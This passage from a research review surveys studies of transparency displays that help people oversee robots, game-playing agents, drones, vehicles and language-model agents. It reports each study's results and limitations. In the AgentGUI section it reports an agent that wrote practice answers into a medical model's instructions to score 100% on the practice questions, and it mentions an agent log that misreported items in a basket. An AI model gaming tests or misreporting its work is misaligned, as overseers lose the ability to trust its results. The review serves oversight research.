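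Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019), in *Robots That Make Sense*, moved the display to a phone. Their app tracks R5 through the phone's camera and draws the robot's plan next to it. In an experiment with 45 people, those with the app rated the robot as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5), livelier and friendlier, but no more intelligent. The paper labels its two groups inconsistently, and these figures follow its account of the results. Rotsidis and colleagues predicted that the app would make people's mental models more accurate, which these ratings do not measure. Seeing the robot as friendlier could even be a disadvantage if it made people less likely to check a robot that was behaving badly.

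*SHRIMP* (2026), a study of household robots, also relies on ratings. Participants gave instructions for jobs such as setting a table, and rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit the robot's plan than when they could not see it (p = 0.026). Some used the plan to find where the robot had misunderstood their instructions, which is closer to oversight than describing what a robot is for. None of these newer studies repeats the original comparison between people with and without ABOD3.

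### Saliency maps and reward bars

R5's designers wrote its drives by hand, so its display could show them by name. An agent that learns to play a game from the game's screen has no named drives to display, so researchers have tried to show what it responds to and what reward it predicts.

A saliency map is a layer of colour over the agent's view, with stronger colour where the image had more influence on its choice. One way to calculate this is to cover parts of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. Another is to work backwards through the agent's neural network from the Q-value of the chosen action. The calculation divides this Q-value among the units in the network's last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, until it reaches the pixels. The shares in every layer add up to the original value:

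Q(s, a) = Σ Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit or pixel j. If an action has a Q-value of 12, the pixels showing a nearby ghost might receive a total relevance of 7 and the rest of the screen 5. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, warn that such relevance maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

Reward bars show what the agent expects instead of what it responds to. They divide a Q-value by type of reward:

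Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For the warehouse robot, each option would have one bar for the delivery and one for the moves:

| Option | Delivery | Moves | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | +10 | −4 | 6 |
| Right aisle | +10 | −4.4 | 5.6 |
| Charger first | +10 | −9 | 1 |

An overseer can see that the robot expects to deliver the parcel whichever way it goes, and that it chose the left aisle to save moves. The bars would also show a wrongly set delivery reward, which a total can hide, as with the taxi's fare. But the agent must keep a separate estimate for each type of reward while it learns.

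Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward bars with 124 non-experts. Participants saw one display, both or neither while they watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Anderson and colleagues then scored their mental models of the agent. Only people who saw both displays scored significantly higher than those who saw neither.

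A later summary of this research, in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), differs slightly. It reports that reward bars also had a significant benefit on their own, while the benefit of saliency maps was uncertain (p = 0.086). In both accounts, the two together helped, but saliency maps alone did not clearly help. The maps also gave no clear advantage when people had to predict the agent's next action, so being able to describe an agent better did not necessarily make people better at predicting it.

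In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people also predicted a program's behaviour no better with saliency maps than with ordinary screenshots. The program played Pacman, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and the maps highlighted whole objects, such as a ghost, instead of separate pixels. People were able to read the maps, since they could match them to the right scenes in the game. People who know the rules can often guess a sensible move without help, which may partly explain the result. A map would be most useful when the program does something strange, and a test made up mainly of ordinary moves would hardly measure this.

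### Which moments to show

Both kinds of display explain one moment at a time, so someone still has to choose which moments to show. Huber and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them with Pacman agents. They trained three agents with different rewards: one with the usual points, one with points only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty when a ghost catches it. They then recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and made short video summaries.

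One kind of summary showed five moments chosen at random, while the other showed five important and varied moments. A program scored importance by the gap between the two highest Q-values and skipped moments that were too similar to those it had already chosen. Each moment came with the ten steps before and after it.

An earlier version of the method used the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. Huber and colleagues changed it because a Pacman agent has nine actions and may hardly ever try some of them, so the Q-values of those actions can be arbitrarily low. But the new measure, the gap between the two highest Q-values, can underrate a moment when two actions do almost the same thing. If "left" is worth 10, "up-left" 9.9 and everything else 2, the moment scores only 0.1, even though going the wrong way would be much worse.

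Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and assigned them to four groups. Two groups watched videos of random moments from the agents' play, and two watched important moments. One group of each kind also saw saliency maps. Participants first played Pacman and passed quizzes on the rules and the videos. They then chose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would like to play for them, earning a bonus if it was the better player. Huber and colleagues covered the score on the screen so that people had to judge the play.

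| | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score for choosing objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Comparisons in which people chose the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

With random moments and no maps, people chose the better agent only slightly more often than chance. Important moments raised the figure to 70% (p = 0.014) and helped people identify the objects that mattered (p = 0.008). The saliency maps had no significant benefit in either task. They seemed to help people compare agents when the moments were random (p = 0.062), but people scored lower at choosing objects with them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the maps helped. A test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.07 for the lower object scores, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

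The maps may have helped people describe the agents in their own words. When people saw important moments, their descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). People with maps more often noticed that the agents responded mainly to things close to Pacman. But fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the coloured highlights, so many people may have ignored them.

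Choosing the better of two agents is closer to an overseer's work than describing an agent is, because the choice has a right answer and a reward for finding it. But an overseer often has only one agent and must decide whether it is good enough. Someone who correctly prefers the best of three bad agents might still be wrong to use it. The summaries can also miss dangers that the agent does not recognise, as a list sorted by criticality can.

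### Explanations for people who have to act

Unlike these experiments, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) asked people to accept or reject an agent's individual decisions, although the agent only gave advice and did not carry out a series of actions. In each of 14 scenarios, participants read a short paragraph about an imaginary person and answered a multiple-choice question about them. A virtual agent suggested an answer, which was wrong in five scenarios, so someone who always followed its advice would score 64%.

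The 286 participants were in eight groups. One had no explanations, and each of the others had one of these:

- a sentence naming the most important fact in the scenario
- a sentence describing what would have to change for the second-best answer to be right
- a flow chart with three true-or-false questions
- a table with the probability of each answer
- the percentage of experts who chose each answer
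- three similar examples with their answers
- a score for the importance of each fact

Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves. When the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

On a scale from 30 to 210, people rated the sentence about the second-best answer 177 on average, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for the table of probabilities. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, or how often they accepted right or wrong advice. With about 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Still, it shows that ratings can differ clearly without a comparable difference in performance.

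Individuals who rated the explanations more highly also tended to trust the agent more (a correlation of 0.56), but their ratings were again only weakly related to their number of correct answers (0.15). Squaring these correlations shows that ratings shared about 31% of their variation with trust and only 2% with correct answers.

The explanations always supported the agent's suggestion, so people had to find the mistakes with their own common sense. The explanations could not have helped much unless they gave people a reason to doubt the wrong answers. Explanations from a real system might help more if they revealed a weak reason for a wrong answer, or less if they were hard to read.

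### Working alongside an agent

Some people have to understand an agent while busy with their own part of a task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) studied this with Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and build things. A person and a software agent worked together on a house. The agent collected materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

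Paleja and colleagues tested two displays against a condition with no explanation. One was a short phrase giving the agent's current choice. The other was a decision tree with the current path highlighted, so people could see which conditions had led to the choice and what would change it. The agent used this same tree to choose its actions, and it had only two levels of questions and four possible results. People could also always see the game from the agent's viewpoint.

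In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and with neither. Every two minutes, the game stopped and they answered questions about it. Neither display helped them say what was happening at that moment, probably because they could already see it. Both displays helped them understand how the agent made its decisions. The tree also made them better at predicting the agent's behaviour than they were without an explanation (p < 0.05).

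Thirty people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours took part in a second experiment. They built the house once alone and three times with the agent, once with each display and once without a display. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on their times in the first build. The novices were significantly faster with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them.

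The tree helped people predict the agent when they were only watching, but it did not help novices finish the house sooner. Reading it took attention away from building. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good enough idea of what a helpful teammate would do, so the tree distracted them for little benefit. Experts were also slower when the display included the agent's estimate of what they were doing as well as its own choices, which supports this explanation. However, Paleja and colleagues defined the two groups after seeing the building times, and 13 novices are too few to show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

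Both novices and experts rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations, although the two behaved in the same way. Designers who relied on these ratings would have chosen the tree for everyone, even though it slowed the experts down and the novices worked faster with a short phrase.

### Who gained, and at what cost

| Outcome | Evidence of improvement | No clear improvement, or a loss |
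|---|---|---|
| Describing what an agent does and why | ABOD3, spoken choices, reward bars with saliency maps, important moments | Saliency maps alone |
| Predicting an agent's behaviour | A decision tree, for people who were only watching | Saliency maps |
| Choosing the better agent | Important moments | Saliency maps |
| Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice | None | All seven explanations that Silva and colleagues tested |
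| Finishing a shared task quickly | A short phrase, for novices | Any explanation, for experts |

The best evidence that displays help comes from untrained people who have time to watch an agent and only have to describe it. When people have to use what they have learned, the benefits are smaller and depend more on the person. However, more experience does not always make a display less useful. In the study by Huber and colleagues, the few participants with training in AI, only four or five per group, seemed to choose the better agent more often with saliency maps. This may be because they knew how the maps work. A Minecraft expert has a different kind of knowledge, which can make an explanation unnecessary rather than easier to read.

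The main drawback of these displays is that they take attention, which matters most when the person has something else to do. A designer could show a short phrase by default and let people open the full tree when the agent surprises them, although Paleja and colleagues did not test this combination. Displays can also make people more confident, or make them like the agent more, without helping them judge it.

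Wortham and colleagues could put a warm radiator in R5's pen to test whether ABOD3 helps people notice the robot's mistakes. R5's sensor responds to heat, so the robot might flash its lights at the radiator as if it had detected a person. Visitors might take this for part of a routine unless they could also see ABOD3's display. There they would see "Detect Human" light up while R5 faced the radiator, and could realise that the robot had made a mistake.

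## Simulated control tasks: operators supervising vehicles and aircraft

An operator supervising a vehicle may have to make a decision before it reaches the next junction, whereas visitors to R5's pen could watch the robot for as long as they liked and misunderstand it without consequence. The vehicle and any others in the operator's care keep moving while the operator reads an explanation. Many of these agents carry out their plans unless someone stops them, so an operator who is still reading has in effect approved the plan.

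The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively, as van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). Operators therefore need displays that are quick to read but still expose rare mistakes.

### Three levels of information

A model from the US Army Research Laboratory sets out what such a display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a theory of situation awareness by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing environment: what is there, what it means and what will probably happen next. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, sorts information about an agent into three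 similar levels:

- Level 1: the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions
- Level 2: its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are

In a hypothetical example, a driverless truck has to take medical supplies to a field hospital. The valley road is 12 kilometres long and the ridge track is 18. The truck proposes the ridge track, and its operator has 30 seconds to object.

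| Level | What the display adds | A mistake the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The truck's position, its battery at 70%, the hospital it is heading for, and the ridge track as its route | It is heading for the wrong hospital |
| 2 | A red zone on the valley road for radio jamming, and the truck's rule that staying in contact matters more than a short route | Soldiers removed the jammer an hour ago |
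| 3 | Arrival in 45 to 55 minutes, with 10% to 34% of the battery left | The hospital needs the supplies within 40 minutes |

With Level 1 alone, the operator sees that the truck has chosen the longer route but not why. As with the invoice dates, the operator also needs outside knowledge to notice any of the three mistakes. If nobody has reported that the jammer is gone, Level 2 makes an unnecessary detour look sensible.

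In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not require a display to show every level. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and the expected outcome (Level 3). The truck's operator could reject the ridge track as too slow without learning about the jamming. But if the jammer were still there, the operator might then send the truck down the valley road and lose contact with it.

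Chen and colleagues' model adds a fifth outcome to the four ways of accepting or rejecting right and wrong advice. In this outcome, the operator rightly rejects a plan but replaces it with another bad one. Chen and colleagues expected better displays to lower trust when the displays reveal that an agent is unreliable. They expected workload to rise, because operators have more to read, unless the display also does some of their calculations for them.

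### A display for the Autonomous Squad Member

The laboratory tried the model on a small ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues assigned 45 college students to three displays, 15 to each. All the students watched an icon of the vehicle move along a fixed route on a map.

The first display had four icons showing the condition of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. Each icon turned from green to yellow or red as that condition got worse. The second display added coloured zones for shelling, radio contact and terrain, with red for hazards and green for advantages. These zones represented Level 2, although they showed only what could affect the vehicle, not how it weighed one hazard against another. The third display added icons for the vehicle's expected condition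 at the end of the route and gave uncertain zones a different opacity from certain ones.

During six missions, the students answered questions such as which resource had last declined. They also rated their workload, their trust in the vehicle and the usability of the display.

| | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions that every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
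| Trust before and after | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Workload | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 66 | 78 | 70 |

The groups differed significantly on the four questions combined (p = 0.014), but their average scores were almost the same and no single question showed a significant difference. When asked what hazard the vehicle had last passed through, students with the first display scored 37%, compared with about 80% for the others. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the main comparison because the first display did not show hazards.

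The change in trust also differed between the groups (p = 0.045), and trust rose only with the second display. This result is weak because no two groups differed significantly when compared directly, and a second trust scale showed no such effect. Workload and usability did not differ significantly. Boyce and colleagues say the experiment, with only 15 people per group, is best treated as a pilot study.

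The students' comments suggest that they made little use of Level 3. When asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students with the full display named the icons for the vehicle's current state, and none named the icons for its expected state.

The students could not accept, change or stop anything, so the experiment does not show whether any of the displays would help an operator reject a bad plan. Boyce and colleagues counted the rise in trust as partial support for their prediction that fuller displays would increase trust. But they did not vary the vehicle's reliability, so the rise may not have been an improvement.

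### Explanations from several drones at once

Emergency services may want one person to supervise several drones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with DroneResponse, a system for search missions. A drone that detects mist flies lower and slower, and one that detects a person starts following them. Operators see the drones on a map, with video streams at the side.

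In an early trial, 26 students watched recorded missions with detailed explanations of the drones' decisions. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore introduced a minimal explanation, which shows the event and the drone's response next to the drone's icon on the map. The detailed explanation, which adds a box with the video frames behind the decision, now appears only when the drone's confidence in its decision is low.

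They then tested five videos of about 90 seconds each. Seventy-eight online workers without drone expertise each watched one video, which stopped after a drone had explained its behaviour, and answered questions about the mission. Seven people with drone experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five.

| Video | Online workers' correct answers about the mission | Median workload |
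|---|---|---|
| One drone mistakes an object for a person and follows it | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly detects mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone finds a real person, another reports mist that isn't there; minimal explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| The same two kinds of event; detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| One drone asks for manual control, another changes its route; both are right | 49% | 74 |

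When two events happened at once, 64% of the online workers understood both drones' actions with minimal explanations, and 48% did with detailed ones. About 16 people watched each video on average, so this gap amounts to two or three people and could be due to chance. Workload ratings were almost the same for both kinds of explanation, and higher than for the videos with a single event. The number of events seems to have mattered more than the length of the explanations. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

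Both groups tended to accept incorrect reports from the drones. Five of the seven experts accepted that the drone in the first video had found a person. In the third video, all seven confirmed the real person in the video stream, but only two noticed that the other drone had wrongly reported mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to believe the drones. But every video had explanations, so the study cannot show what people would have believed without them. The first video may also have been harder to judge. Of the 15 complaints online workers made about recognising objects in the video streams, 10 were about this video.

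The third video exposes a weakness in the rule for showing details. The drone that wrongly reported mist was confident, so the display left out the box with the video frames. An operator could still open the video stream, but the design gives the least help in checking a drone that is confident but wrong.

### Watching an algorithm search for a path

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, used data from a path-planning algorithm to display how it searches for a route. They tested the displays on 40 staff and students at Delft University of Technology who had no detailed knowledge of path planning.

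Half of the participants studied Theta*, which searches a grid and takes straight shortcuts wherever no obstacle is in the way. The other half studied Informed RRT*, which scatters random points over the map and grows a branching tree of possible paths from the start. Everyone saw five levels of display in the same order. These levels are specific to path planning and differ from those of the SAT model. The first showed the path and its constraints. Later ones added the grid or the random points, the places the algorithm had explored, and the tree of paths it had built. The last animated the whole search.

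At each level, participants could add obstacles and watch the path change. They then answered the same eight questions, such as whether the algorithm always finds the shortest path, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta*: correct answers | 32% | 42% | 44% | 49% | 54% |
| Theta*: confidence | 59 | 63 | 66 | 70 | 75 |
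| Informed RRT*: correct answers | 47% | 53% | 57% | 61% | 63% |
| Informed RRT*: confidence | 57 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 73 |

Scores were significantly higher at Level 5 than at Level 1 for both algorithms. However, two of the questions had two possible answers and the other six had four, so guessing would give an average score of 31%. People studying Theta* began at about that score and still got nearly half of the answers wrong at the end.

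Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because by Level 5 people had already worked with the algorithm and answered the same questions four times. Zou and Borst kept the order fixed because each level includes everything from the levels below it. A second group that stayed at Level 1 for five rounds would have shown how much people learn from repetition alone.

Participants' confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. Theta* searches points, but the display coloured whole grid squares, so at the higher levels some participants concluded that the algorithm searches areas and changed correct answers to incorrect ones. The display failed Mackinlay's criterion of expressiveness because it conveyed something that was not in the data.

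The participants had time to explore, and the questions were about how an algorithm works in general. An air traffic controller could answer all of them correctly and still overlook that a proposed path crosses closed airspace. Recording the data for the displays slowed the algorithms by less than 20%, but turning it into pictures could take much longer. For urgent work, Zou and Borst recommend the finished tree instead of the full animation.

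### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) compared how often people rejected bad advice with a basic and a fuller display, whereas the three studies above did not compare rejection with and without an explanation. In 200 simulated missions, 131 undergraduates chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle and was right in 75% of missions. The students had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle.

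In half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed bar charts with the score the Recommender calculated for each vehicle and the conditions included in the calculation. When the Recommender failed to include the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

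With the fuller display, the students accepted correct advice more often, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. They also made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload and more trust.

Two measures from signal detection theory help to separate these effects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A higher d′ means that people distinguish better between right and wrong advice. A lower c means that they are more inclined to agree, whatever the advice. The figures in this table are invented:

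| Effect of the display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic display) | 120 of 150 | 25 of 50 | 72.5% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| People recognise right advice more often | 135 of 150 | 25 of 50 | 80% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| People just agree more often | 135 of 150 | About 34 of 50 | 76% | 0.84 | −0.86 |

As in the second row, the students' d′ and their tendency to agree both increased, which left them no better at catching mistakes. In the third row, accuracy rises only because people check less, and a study that reported only accuracy would not show this.

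About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). Seeing this had no overall effect on their decisions. When the Recommender was less confident, the students took longer and became more suspicious, rejecting more wrong advice but also more right advice, without getting better at telling the two apart.

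*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use the charts more carefully if they had asked for them. The task was similar, with 73 students in the first of two experiments and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. When students could choose between the two displays, they picked the fuller one in 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. A warning that a mistake would have serious consequences did not affect their choice. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

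In these experiments, the fuller display sped up decisions but did not improve accuracy, even when everyone had to use it. Tatasciore and colleagues had recruited enough people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they had found before, so this is a serious failure to repeat the earlier result. One possible reason is that the two fixed displays now alternated at random instead of staying the same for 100 missions, which gave students less chance to get used to the charts.

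Tatasciore and colleagues combined all their studies with this task and found that the fuller display did improve accuracy, as well as speed, workload and trust. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also reports all four benefits. Some participants in that study received feedback meant to match their trust to the automation's performance, but the feedback did not make their decisions more accurate.

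### Reviews and meta-analyses

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in work where safety is critical. They screened 1,575 papers published between 2000 and early 2021, and 17 met their criteria. Nine of these came from military research, and eight used the SAT model. Overall, people with more transparent displays had better situation awareness and performed better, without a higher workload. The evidence was more favourable when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it than when they only monitored it, as the students did in the Squad Member experiment.

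The results varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well designers had built the information into the main display. Two earlier reviews, each of five experiments, had also found inconsistent results. Van de Merwe and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, which excluded technical reports such as the one on the Squad Member. If journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect, this rule would make transparency look more beneficial than it is.

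*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which combined effect sizes across studies. It found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed. Transparency also made people depend more on automation. People may have recognised good advice more often, or the results may be partly because they checked less, as in the third row of the table.

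Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less favourable: its combined analysis of ten studies did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average. This does not outright contradict Sargent and colleagues, because an analysis of ten studies with differing results can be consistent with both a useful benefit and none. The combined result of Tatasciore and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because all their studies used the same task and the benefit may not extend to other displays.

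### Overload and overreliance

Critics of transparency predict that operators who try to read everything will be slow and tired, and that those who don't may accept bad advice merely because it comes with an explanation.

The best evidence for overload comes from a study by Helldin, summarised in Chan's *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (2017). Participants classified targets with no help, with an agent's suggestions, or with its suggestions and reasons. More transparency improved their performance, but they took longer and reported a higher workload. The display with reasons contained far more information than the others, and participants thought more training would have made them faster.

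The charts for choosing a vehicle had the opposite effect on time and workload, probably because students no longer had to do the arithmetic themselves. Chen and colleagues had suggested that this could offset the extra time and effort of reading more. But students who rely on the Recommender's arithmetic adopt its mistakes. If the Recommender leaves out the rain, its final scores still look complete, and a student who compares only the heights of the bars will agree with the wrong advice. Having the arithmetic done for them could therefore explain both why students decided faster and why they didn't catch more errors.

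It is also unclear whether transparency helps when people are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fuller displays did not offset the harm from time pressure or a second task. However, Chan describes a study by Rovira and colleagues in which information about the context of an agent's decision improved performance only when the task was demanding. If overload were the main problem, that information should have helped least when people were busiest.

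The evidence that people accept advice too readily is more consistent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at distinguishing it from right advice. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, a fuller display helped participants reject the automation's mistakes when they knew that it was often wrong. The display did not help when they knew that the automation was usually right, perhaps because they did not look at it closely enough.

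### From simulators to real work

If Gegoff and colleagues are right, laboratory results may overstate how many errors operators would catch. The Recommender was wrong in a fifth or a quarter of missions, so students had good reason to stay alert, and they learned after each mission whether it had been right. An operator whose agent makes one mistake in a thousand missions has much less reason to check, and may learn of a mistake only after it has caused damage.

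The tasks were also simpler than real work because the students had nothing else to do, whereas someone in charge of real vehicles also has to answer the radio and follow the rest of the operation. The students chose between only two vehicles, so anyone who rejected wrong advice made the right choice. Such a task cannot measure the fifth outcome that Chen and colleagues describe, in which an operator rejects a bad plan and makes another one.

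Most participants were students or online workers, who know less than real operators and have less at stake. Expertise does not always prevent errors, since most of the seven participants with drone experience also believed a person was present when no one was. But results from seven volunteers watching unfamiliar software on video are weak evidence of how a trained crew would perform with its own equipment.

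Several research groups have tested experts in more realistic simulations. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists experiments on supervising automated cars, manoeuvring soldiers and navigating ships, as well as nuclear control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021). According to its summary, these studies generally support the view that transparency improves performance. This is the best reason to think that the benefits extend beyond students. However, the summary does not separate accepting right advice from rejecting wrong advice, and the students improved only at accepting right advice.

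The review by van de Merwe and colleagues found that results also depended partly on how well designers had integrated the new information into the main display. Nuclear operators already have many displays to watch, so an explanation that works on a student's single screen could help much less in a control room if operators had to turn away from the reactor's instruments to read it.

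## Studies of people checking the work of language-model agents

People often do something else while a language-model agent works on a long task. Unlike operators supervising a moving vehicle, they usually have time to study the result before accepting it. But they did not watch the agent work, so they have to judge it from its answer and execution trace.

### Finding events in a trace

VibeTrace draws a coding agent's run as a path of linked actions. An icon shows the type of each action, larger nodes mark actions that took longer, and failed actions are red. If the user returns to an earlier step and redirects the agent, the new path branches off from the old one.

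*From Watching to Steering* compares VibeTrace's picture with the native log of OpenCode, the coding agent on which VibeTrace is built. Its designers took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered all ten questions, five with the picture and five with the log. Two versions of the questionnaire swapped the formats, so each excerpt appeared as both a picture and a log.

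People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the picture and 76% with the log (p < 0.01). They took 44.0 seconds per question with the picture and 99.7 with the log (p < 0.001).

This is good evidence that the picture helps people find and explain events when they know what to look for. It does not show whether they would notice a problem unprompted, because asking them where an error occurred reveals that there is one.

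The designers also watched eight experienced users work with VibeTrace. One of them asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page. He noticed three red nodes. The first marked a web search that had exceeded a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two marked the failures that prevented the web page from being made. The agent had tried to save its notes with a command that was too long, and then with a tool it did not have. The red nodes drew his attention to the failures, but he learned their cause from the agent's written summary at the end of the path.

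Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, report similar gains from an interface that shows several agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens a feed of the agent's activity, a chart of how long each step took, and its files and terminal output. They compared it with Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the open-source agent they used. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run in the dashboard.

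Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), though the dashboard average would have been about 84% without one person who scored 50%. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

The clearest gain was for questions about how the agent had spent its time, which people answered 59 seconds faster with AgentGUI than with the dashboard (p = 0.008). The significance test counts how many of the 2⁸ = 256 ways of assigning a plus or minus sign to eight people's differences would give an average at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008, which requires all eight differences to have the same sign, so all eight people must have been faster with AgentGUI.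 This is not surprising, because AgentGUI has a chart of these times, while people using the dashboard had to work them out from message times.

In one of the runs, the agent behaved in a way that an overseer should reject. Its task was to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical questions, but it broke the rules by writing the answers to the practice questions into the instructions. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on new ones. Zhao and colleagues grouped their results by type of question and do not report how many people would have rejected this run.

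### Reviewing a long research run

*Atlas* addresses agent runs that may last for hours and produce more than a hundred papers, hypotheses and experiments for a researcher to review. Its main view is a tree with the research goal at the root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. Users can also rearrange the same outputs, for example in a table to compare papers or on a timeline to see when they appeared.

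Fourteen researchers reviewed two long runs, one with Atlas and one with a standard workspace that contained a chat and the agent's outputs. Both included the complete transcript. The researchers said that with Atlas they could see the agent's decisions more clearly, make better sense of its outputs and relate them more easily to the goal. They also reported a much lower workload. These ratings describe how the review felt, so they do not show that the researchers drew more accurate conclusions.

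The interviews that preceded Atlas show how hard some errors are to find. One of the twelve interviewees had confirmed that an agent followed its plan, but later discovered a coding error that affected the result. Another found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. A tree of decisions would reveal the reduced sample only if the program that drew it included the sample size among the decisions.

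### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people notice when an agent's answer is wrong. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can change the plan or take over the browser.

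In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. Some attempts ended early because of technical problems or lack of time. The others often ended with a wrong result, even though a person was supervising the agent:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
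| Calculate a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium task involved two adults and two children visiting four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added side dishes, and the log listed all three items as being in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two items. A more readable log would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

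Some of the agent's choices were questionable but not clearly wrong. It usually assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed this assumption. Ticket prices also varied from day to day. Of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. No action failed in these cases, so a display that highlights only failures would not have drawn attention to them.

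### Three summaries of the same kind of work

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a paragraph about the answer and how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots as citations. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers prepared all three by hand, and people could still open the full trace.

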